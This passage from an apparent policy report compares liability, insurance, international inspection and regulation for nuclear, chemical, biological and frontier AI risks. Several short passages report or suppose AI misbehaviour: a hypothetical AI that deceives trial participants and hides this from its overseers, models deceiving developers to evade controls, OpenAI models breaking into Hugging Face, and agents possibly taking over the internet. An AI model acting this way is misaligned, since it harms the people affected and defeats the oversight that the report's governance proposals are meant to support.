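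Supporters of the Price-Anderson Act reply that bankruptcy would have capped the payments anyway. Without the Act, victims of an accident at a plant whose owner was worth $10 billion could have collected at most that much, perhaps after years in court. The Act gives them a claim on the whole industry. In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission advised Congress to keep the Act with only modest changes, because it provides for prompt and fair settlement of claims. Congress has since extended it to 2065.

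Supporters also argue that insurers provide additional safety inspections. Trout describes how American Nuclear Insurers, an insurance pool, sends specialist engineers to plants and shares their recommendations with the owners. Competing insurers might hesitate to pay for such advice because a rival could copy it, but this pool has no competitor for public liability cover. A separate insurer owned by the utilities covers damage to the plants and requires its customers to join INPO, the industry's peer-review body.

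The critics are right that the cap is a subsidy, but the Act has probably still left the public better off than ordinary lawsuits would have. It does more to compensate victims than to encourage owners and insurers to prevent severe accidents. The owner that causes an accident contributes no more per reactor to the industry pool than any other owner, and the insurers lose the same $500 million whether the damage is $1 billion or $90 billion. This weakness matters less for reactors than it might for other technologies, because much the same failures cause moderate and terrible releases, so an inspector trying to prevent moderate releases also helps to prevent terrible ones.

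Some other countries share the cost with taxpayers more openly. Under the Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability, the minimum contributions are €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026).

### Insurance for pathogen research

Farquhar and colleagues want to put a price on the risk that dangerous biological research poses to the public. Grant reviewers already compare uncertain scientific benefits with a project's cost, but that cost leaves out this risk. If the cost included it, reviewers could decide in the usual way, and scientists would have a reason to choose safer methods.

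Two proposals would make laboratories pay for the risks their research creates. One would make them strictly liable for accidents and require them to buy insurance. The other would have a public body estimate each project's expected harm and charge the laboratory for it. Insurers would have a reason to estimate the risk accurately, because they would lose money if they underestimated it. The public charge could also cover terrorists' use of published results, because nobody would have to prove afterwards which laboratory was responsible.

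The dispute over H5N1 shows how hard it would be to set this price. If officials valued each life at $6 million, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate of 2,000 expected deaths a year would add $12 billion a year to the cost of one laboratory's work, which would end the research. If an outbreak killed 20 million people, Fouchier's estimate of one outbreak in 33 billion years would add about $3,600 a year, too little to change anything.

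A severe pandemic would also bankrupt any insurer, so Farquhar and colleagues accept a cap on liability and leave the worst risks to regulators. The cap would greatly weaken the price signal. If cover were capped at $10 billion, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a pandemic would add only about $1 million to the annual premium. The public charge needs no cap, because the laboratory pays for the expected harm in advance.

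Raising premiums after an accident would also give laboratories a reason to hide accidents. Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding such increases, which would protect honest reporting but stop insurers from using some of their best evidence of risk.

### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes that courts make AI companies pay for the risk of catastrophe through punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation. If an AI system caused a small harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the company would pay for that risk as well as for the harm.

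In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages. A company that expected such judgments would have to account for the larger danger.

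American courts could not easily do this now. They normally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and they resist awards many times the size of the compensation. In this case, the award would be 200 times the compensation. Courts also have no precedent for counting harm that never occurred. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route.

Someone would also have to estimate the 0.2 per cent. Weil replies that every safety rule depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury would know more than a regulator because it would have seen how the system failed. But Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects juries' estimates to vary so much that companies might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good engineering.

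The proposal's main weakness is that it depends on near misses that lead to lawsuits. The $2 billion covers the full expected harm only if every equally risky use of AI leads to a successful lawsuit. If only one in ten did, the award would have to be $20 billion, and more companies would be unable to pay. A system that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would never lead to a lawsuit. Companies might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without reducing the larger danger. Weil acknowledges these limits and would also require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy this insurance nor raise enough money to insure itself could not release the model.

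### A nuclear model for AI

Trout would apply much of the Price-Anderson Act to AI. The developer of a frontier model would be strictly liable for a "Critical AI Occurrence", meaning an event that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, up to a legal cap, and it would have to carry insurance. Trout expects insurers to pool their money, study how accidents might happen, inspect developers and lobby for stricter rules, as nuclear insurers have done. "Critical AI Occurrence" would need a careful definition, since *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns of disputes over what counts as an AI incident.

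Trout says the cap should be well above what a developer could pay, but doubts that a cap much above about $200 billion would make developers more careful. These positions are harder to reconcile now than they were in 2024. Common Dreams cites a valuation of nearly $2 trillion for Anthropic. That value would fall sharply after a disaster, but a $200 billion cap might still protect the company from claims it could afford.

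Weil rejects the nuclear model for a different reason. Society can tolerate a cap on a reactor owner's liability because regulators know how to make reactors safe. Nobody knows how to do this for very capable AI systems, so Weil wants their developers to be liable for the full cost of the worst outcomes.

Trout has a separate plan for harms that no insurer could cover. A developer would pay the government a fee before each large training run, based on the run's computing power and estimated risk. The risk estimate would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, the government would pay more for answers that turned out to be more common than the experts had predicted. It could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. Part of the fee revenue would fund safety research.

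The fee is the only AI proposal that would charge for an extinction risk before an accident or a near miss. The trillion-dollar firm in the earlier example would owe $100 billion if the experts put its risk at 1 in 1,000, but only $100 million if they put it at 1 in a million. The survey rewards experts for honest answers, but those answers could still be wrong, and nobody could check them against a record of past extinctions. Even so, a fee based on rough estimates would probably influence a developer more than the threat of a lawsuit, since nobody could sue after an extinction.

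### How insurers treated AI in 2026

Insurers were already covering a great deal of AI risk without planning to. Most business policies did not mention AI, so they neither clearly covered nor excluded it. The insurance broker Aon estimated that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk was in such policies, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

Many insurers were preparing to stop covering harm from generative AI. In January 2026, the organisation that drafts standard American insurance policies introduced optional exclusions for such harm. By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states but had not yet used them widely, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* expects exclusions to spread to policies that protect company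 directors and professionals. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called the exclusions a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to look for cover elsewhere.

Insurers that cover cyberattacks, by contrast, began to include AI explicitly, though often for small amounts. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 for a claim involving AI.

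The leading developers could not buy adequate cover. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offered up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. The head of a specialist AI insurer said that the biggest companies were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sold it.

Insurers most fear a common-cause failure, in which one fault causes many losses at once. They can pay for many separate accidents because these rarely happen together, but three companies supply more than 80 per cent of the AI models that businesses build on. An Aon executive said that the industry could absorb one loss of $400 million but not 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's mistake. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a limit on the largest possible loss among the traditional conditions for insurability, and losses from an AI catastrophe might have no such limit.

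*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that businesses could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers shared data and tested systems regularly. Because the technology changes so quickly, old claims would be a poor guide to prices, and insurers would rely more on those tests. For catastrophes, the paper suggests layered cover like that for nuclear power, perhaps with an insurer owned by AI developers and backed by the government. Trout now works for a company that develops standards for insuring AI and would benefit from a larger market.

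Insurance might also discourage honest reporting of safety problems inside AI companies. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that an insurer could sometimes refuse to cover executives if staff had already reported the problem internally. This could push executives to fix problems, but it could also persuade them they are better off without a written report.

A law requiring $10 billion of insurance before the release of a frontier model would currently work as a moratorium for any developer that could not set aside the money itself. The richest developers probably could, but then no insurer would inspect them.

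## Treaties and international inspection

A law that requires insurance or bans an experiment applies only in the country that passes it. The American physicist Richard Seed, who wanted to be the first to clone a human being, threatened to do it in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned cloning. Wilson cites this case to argue that only a global treaty can control technologies whose accidents would harm everyone. A pandemic that starts in a badly run laboratory also reaches countries with excellent laboratories. Countries with strict rules may also lose business to those with lax rules.

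A treaty can hold every country to the same rules, but each government will want to know that the others are obeying them. International inspectors check this for nuclear and chemical weapons, but not for biological ones.

### Nuclear safeguards

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 1970 and has 191 members. It recognises five of them as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The others promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their nuclear material. The IAEA compares part of this work, known as safeguards, to auditing a bank:

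1. The government declares what nuclear material it has, where it is and how each facility is designed.
2. Inspectors compare these declarations with the plant's own records and with the building itself.
3. They count items such as fuel rods, weigh some and scan others with radiation detectors. They also send small samples to a laboratory for more precise measurement.
4. They seal containers and leave cameras running, so that they can tell later whether anyone has moved the material.
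5. They wipe dust from surfaces, because it may contain traces of plutonium or enriched uranium that the government did not declare.
6. Analysts compare all this with satellite images and other information, and question the government about anything that does not fit. The IAEA then reports a conclusion about the country every year.

In 2023, the agency had about 26,000 seals and 1,376 cameras in place, and its staff spent more than 14,000 days in the field. Its regular safeguards budget was €162 million.

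To judge how much missing material matters, the IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of separated plutonium within about a month, because a country could turn it into bomb parts in weeks. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that both quantities should be about eight times smaller. If that is right, a country could take enough plutonium for several bombs before the loss counted as significant.

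Measurement errors make accounting harder at large plants. Suppose a plant extracts 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year from used fuel, and its measurements are uncertain by 1 per cent:

0.01 × 8,000 kg = 80 kg, or ten significant quantities

Accounting alone could not reveal the theft of one bomb's worth from such a plant, so inspectors also rely on the seals and cameras.

A bigger weakness of the original system was that inspectors mainly checked what governments had declared. Iraq belonged to the treaty, and inspectors regularly accounted for the reactor fuel at its Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a secret weapons programme, part of which Iraq had hidden within its declared nuclear programme.

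The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which countries can choose to accept. Those that accept it must describe all their nuclear activities, from uranium mines to waste, including research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice and take samples elsewhere. By June 2024, the protocol was in force in 142 countries.

Even with these powers, the agency is slow to rule out secret work. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA concluded all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 countries that had accepted both full safeguards and the protocol. For most of the others, it reached that conclusion only for declared material. In mid-2024, another 18 countries with little or no reported nuclear material still had old agreements that suspend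 the IAEA's right to inspect them.

Finding a violation is easier than stopping it. In 1992, samples suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. It refused to let inspectors into two suspected waste sites, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them by the 1970s. Safeguards probably helped keep the number low, along with military alliances that made a national bomb seem unnecessary. But safeguards do not limit existing nuclear arsenals, which are large enough to cause a global catastrophe.

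### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Each member must declare any chemical weapons it has and destroy them while inspectors watch. In July 2023, the United States destroyed the last of the roughly 72,000 tonnes that members had declared. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants to check that nobody is making new weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out this work with about 500 staff and €70 million a year, as Rhodes and Kemp (2024) report in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*.

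Any member can also demand a short-notice search of a suspicious site in another member's territory. No member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may fear that a search would find nothing and appear to clear a guilty country.

Inspectors have been much better at removing large stockpiles than at finding small ones. In September 2017, the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all its declared chemical weapons. Less than six months later, someone used Novichok, a Russian nerve agent, in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blames Russia for the attack. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals after joining the treaty in 2013 but kept some weapons. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* welcomes the destruction of 42 Syrian munitions in August 2026, nearly two years after the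 fall of the government that had hidden them.

A small hidden stock of nerve agent can kill many people, but it cannot multiply. Inspectors who find most of the chemical weapons therefore prevent most of the possible harm. Finding most stocks of a contagious virus does not give the same protection, because a single remaining vial could start a pandemic.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or keeping germ weapons. It has no inspectors, and Rhodes and Kemp put its support staff at three people. The Soviet Union ran a secret germ weapons programme while it was a member. The treaty also exempts peaceful research, however dangerous. Members have urged one another to make their laboratories safer, but Wilson notes that these appeals are not binding.

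Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, until the Bush administration pulled out of the talks in 2001. It argued that inspections would not work, would harm research on defences against germ weapons and would raise costs for biotechnology companies. The Obama administration also opposed the plan, because a country could easily pass off weapons work as legitimate research.

Biological weapons work is hard to detect through inspections because the same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and staff can clean it before inspectors arrive. Inspectors would have had a reasonable chance of noticing the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people at many sites, but they would be much less likely to find a small team.

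In 2022, members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States* (2025) records that the group failed to finish its report in December 2025. By August 2026, delegates had agreed or nearly agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that they remained divided over trade. Some countries wanted easier access to biological materials and expertise, while others wanted to stay free to refuse exports that might help someone make weapons.

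The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Session Program*. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process could implode if the group fails. Even if the group succeeded, there would still be no inspectors, because the draft's section on verification mostly lists what members might discuss next.

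### What makes a technology checkable

Inspection is most likely to work when a technology needs rare materials and large facilities, and when inspectors can easily tell dangerous uses from peaceful ones.

| Technology | Rare ingredient | Facilities | Peaceful and dangerous uses | What a cheat must hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Large and expensive | Fairly distinct | Kilograms of material and the plant that makes it |
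| Chemical weapons | Some controlled chemicals | Ordinary chemical plants | Distinct for nerve agents, blurred for many other chemicals | Tonnes for a war, far less for a murder |
| Biological weapons | None, once someone has the organism | Possibly one small laboratory | Often differ only in intention | One vial |
| Training frontier AI | Advanced chips | Large data centres | Hard to tell apart | Thousands of chips and what they are computing |
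| Copying a trained AI model | None | None | Hard to tell apart | A computer file |

### Wilson's single treaty

Wilson proposed in 2013 that one treaty should cover genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI. The three fields increasingly overlap, and members could add other technologies later without negotiating a new treaty.

This treaty would make precaution compulsory. If experts found "reasonable grounds for concern" about a technology, every member would have to restrict it, and its supporters would have to rebut the concern. If nobody could estimate the probability of a disaster, members would still have to take affordable steps against the worst case. For example, they might stop scientists from making certain highly lethal viruses until someone had proved that a vaccine worked.

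An expert body of scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of the public would make these decisions. It could require permits or ban a technology outright. Governments could overrule it by a majority or two-thirds vote, and a similar vote could change the treaty for everyone. The model is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Wilson also wants special courts to review disputed projects. American judges generally expect scientific evidence to be testable and accepted by other scientists, which is hard to achieve for an unlikely disaster that must never happen. The new courts would have to consider minority opinions, and for some activities the project's supporters would have to show that the risk was acceptable. Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider did not get a hearing under such rules.

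The remaining parts deal with the public, laboratories and publication:

- People could comment before major decisions, and campaign groups could attend negotiations as observers.
- Laboratories doing dangerous work would have to register, meet binding safety standards and accept inspections. Each country could have only as many as its regulators could properly oversee.
- Scientists would need safety training and would have to monitor their colleagues' conduct, as American lawyers do.
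- Experts could make researchers remove dangerous details from a paper, but could not suppress the whole paper.

The laboratory rules are the most useful part because they would cover the peaceful research that the Biological Weapons Convention leaves out. Countries are least likely to accept the voting rules. The convention's members have struggled for four years to agree on much milder measures, and powerful countries would be even less willing to let a foreign majority control their most valuable industries.

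In *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, Wilson and Baum (2013) acknowledge "treaty fatigue". Some poor countries lack the staff to administer more treaties, and some rich ones do not want to pay for them. Wilson and Baum suggest starting with a new international body that would study the risks and later draft a treaty.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the right to life and the precautionary principle already give countries a legal duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. If courts accepted this argument, campaigners would have a legal basis for demanding action, but governments would still have to agree on specific limits and a way to check compliance.

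### The case for competing states

In *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, the law professor Craig Lerner (2018) argues that a global authority would be both unlikely and dangerous, because the countries with the most to gain from AI or nanotechnology will not give up control of it. In his view, voluntary codes would be easy to ignore, and inspectors with enough power to enforce a strict ban would threaten liberty.

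Lerner also thinks separate countries are better at solving problems. People in one large institution tend to converge on the same view, and dissenters get little reward even if they turn out to be right. If ten independent teams each have a 10 per cent chance of finding a solution, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent

Lerner adds that national governments answer to voters and can act decisively. The United States ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and NASA has found most of the known asteroids that pass near Earth. A global authority convinced it was saving humanity might suppress its critics, and nobody could move abroad to escape it.

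The argument about independent teams is a good reason to have many groups looking for a vaccine or a way to make AI safe. It works the other way when each group could cause the disaster. If ten countries each run a 1 per cent yearly risk of releasing a pandemic virus, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10 per cent a year

The best arrangement may therefore be many independent groups working on protection, with common limits on the most dangerous work.

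Lerner's warning about tyranny is harder to answer. It is a strong objection to an expert body that could ban technologies everywhere, but a much weaker one to an inspectorate like the IAEA, which reports what it finds and leaves enforcement to governments. But a determined country can defy inspectors who lack enforcement powers, as North Korea did.

### An international agency for AI

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that advanced AI might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, many of which discuss this idea. Supporters want such an agency to set safety standards, inspect developers and help countries share the benefits of AI. Critics reply that software is much harder to track than uranium, that AI may change faster than an agency can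 respond, and that private companies do most AI development. They also point out that governments agree less about the danger than they did after the bombing of Hiroshima.

Several of the works study the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international body control uranium and run all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The non-proliferation treaty became possible only after the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. A treaty that froze America's current lead in AI would probably look as unfair to China as the Baruch Plan did to the Soviet Union.

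One response is to offer something in return. Hatz describes a proposal called NPT+, which would limit the spread of advanced AI but share its benefits with countries that went without it. Another proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", relies on threats. Each power would know that its rivals could sabotage its data centres if it tried to achieve dominance through superintelligence. This would need no inspectors, but a country might attack because it overestimated a rival's progress.

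The most developed proposals for verification focus on chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Inspectors could use much of the method used in nuclear inspections. Governments would declare their large data centres, and inspectors would count the chips there and compare the totals with manufacturers' sales records.

A limit on computing power would then play the part of the significant quantity. Suppose a treaty banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip would perform about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations:

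10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10²¹) ≈ 29,000 chips

Hiding that many chips, along with their power supply and cooling, would be difficult. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, about 900 chips would be enough after five years. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink like this, so an AI treaty would need a quick way to lower its limit.

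Chips are also harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. Counting them does not reveal what they are used for, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or run an ordinary online service. Once a developer releases a trained model, or a thief copies it, controls on training come too late.

Despite these problems, Baker, whose work is included in Hatz's review, concludes that checking AI might become no harder than successful nuclear inspections if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance. Hickey, also included in the review, draws on the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles, and recommends making permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. Both approaches take preparation, so governments would do better to fund them before agreeing on a limit.

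### What governments had agreed by December 2026

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue on AI planned for November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis. The incident channel could help stop an accident from becoming a war, but it depends on each side choosing to report what has happened.

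President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), described Xi's position more generally as keeping AI under human control. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government had explained how the promise would work in practice. Compliance would be very hard to check because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a computer's choice.

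None of these agreements limits AI training or lets foreign inspectors into a data centre. The two countries are also still competing over chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy while it tried to develop its own, and that it was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, a few foreign suppliers' sales records will no longer show how many advanced chips it has, and inspectors would need access to Chinese chip factories as well.

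## What frontier AI has and lacks

Governments have no treaty on frontier AI, but the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws to regulate it. The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary agreements. The table shows how far each had adopted the practices used for reactors, aircraft and pathogens by early December 2026.

| Practice | European Union | US states | US federal government |
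|---|---|---|---|
| Risk limit | Absent; developers set their own thresholds | Absent; developers set their own thresholds | Absent; official safety standards proposed |
| Independent risk estimate | Partly in force, through a voluntary code | Absent | Voluntary; compulsory testing proposed |
| Approval before use | Absent | Absent | Proposed; a voluntary review exists |
| Inspection | In force | Illinois audits start in 2028 | Proposed; voluntary audits about to start |
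| Incident reporting | In force | In force in California; New York and Illinois follow in January 2027 | Proposed |
| Power to halt | In force | Absent | Proposed; officials have improvised with export controls |
| Liability | New rules start on 9 December 2026 | Ordinary accident law only | Proposed |
| International checks | Absent | Absent | Absent, apart from an incident channel with China |

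The gap in the first row weakens the other practices, because inspectors and licensing bodies need a standard to judge models against, and no government has set one.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act became law in 2024. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must:

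- test it, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU
- protect it from theft and tampering
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission

These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and require the developer to restrict or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

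The Code of Practice gives companies one way to meet these duties. Those that sign it assess at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. They normally let independent evaluators test a model, unless it closely resembles one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. They also send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report a major security breach such as the theft of a model, ten to report a death and fifteen to report other serious harm. Most leading developers signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

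A developer reports its model to the AI Office but does not have to wait for approval before releasing it. A later recall order from the Commission would cover only the European market, so the developer could keep using the model in California.

European product liability law will also cover software from 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective AI system will be able to claim compensation without proving negligence. However, the law does not require developers to carry insurance, so the damages from a very large accident could exceed what they can pay.

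### California, New York and Illinois

State laws mostly turn existing promises into legal duties. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write and publish such frameworks.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and applies to models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state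 within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the normal deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

Under this approach, each company largely writes the rules it must obey. Britain's Health and Safety Executive can reject an oil platform's safety case, but no state official has that power over an AI framework. The penalties are small too. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company that has to publish a framework.

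The definition of an incident is another weakness. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, though they also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. The NRC's precursor programme, by contrast, draws most of its lessons from events that hurt nobody. OpenAI's models injured no one when they broke into Hugging Face, so it is doubtful whether California's law required a report. An early federal draft would have dropped the requirement of actual harm, but it did not cover deception.

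### Voluntary rules in Washington

Congress has passed no safety law specifically for frontier AI. President Trump took a limited step on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The tests measure only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen might not be covered.

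The order rules out compulsory licensing. An article in Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed it without authority from Congress.

Officials finished the detailed framework by early August but kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even reveal whether a company took part. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered. Secrecy may stop companies from training their models to pass a benchmark, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the benchmark is any good.

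Companies may not feel free to refuse. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary "in name only". In June the government had already used export controls to stop Anthropic from supplying its latest models to foreign nationals. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls that decision arbitrary because officials had apparently reacted to a report that someone had bypassed a model's safeguards, rather than using a formal test or an agreed threshold. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog casts doubt on whether export law allowed the decision. The category that would have covered trained AI models came from a rule that the Trump administration withdrew in May 2025.

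The federal government can therefore halt a model in practice, at least until a court intervenes. But developers cannot know in advance what would trigger a halt, and the public cannot tell whether officials are acting for safety reasons or because they dislike the company.

In September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Four weeks is very little time to find an auditor in a field with so few qualified ones, and only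 the companies' own promise binds them to the deadline.

The Trump administration has made one kind of foreign check on AI harder. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Trump has also dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

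### Three proposals in Congress

Three proposals would give federal oversight a legal basis. All three would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of tests and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
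| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who approves a model? | No routine approval and no binding federal standards | The regulator, before release | No licence, but models must meet official standards |
| Who inspects it? | Private verification organisations | Private verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Who can stop it? | The government | The government | The commerce secretary |

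The SAFE AI Act draft has the most ambitious rule on who pays for harm, one close to strict liability. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, probably including a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

Another issue with the proposals is who pays the inspectors. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would have required the largest developers to hire verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. Lorica compares private testing firms to credit rating agencies, which gave top grades to many bad mortgage securities and were paid by the banks that sold them. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation with independent standards and long experience of how products fail.

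Another answer is for the government to do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government tests could be faster and more independent than tests by a new private industry. It adds that compulsory testing would be effective only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. The NRC's recent loss of experienced reviewers shows that Congress cannot assume CAISI will have them.

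The SAFE draft is also the only one of the three to directly address the speed of development. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or how much the company puts into developing them, and could require a set level of human oversight. It could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research. These powers are the closest any of the proposals comes to a risk limit, although they would restrict the pace of development rather than the probability of catastrophe.

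Most of the SAFE draft would take effect only after 18 months. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but would have to use them before routine inspections had started. Amodei warned in September that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year. If he is even roughly right, the inspections would start too late.

A narrower bill, the American AI Security Act, would require developers to give the NSA 30 days to review a model before release, extendable by another 30. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. American drug law worked in a similar way until 1962. If a model might cause a global catastrophe, its developer should have to wait until the review is finished.

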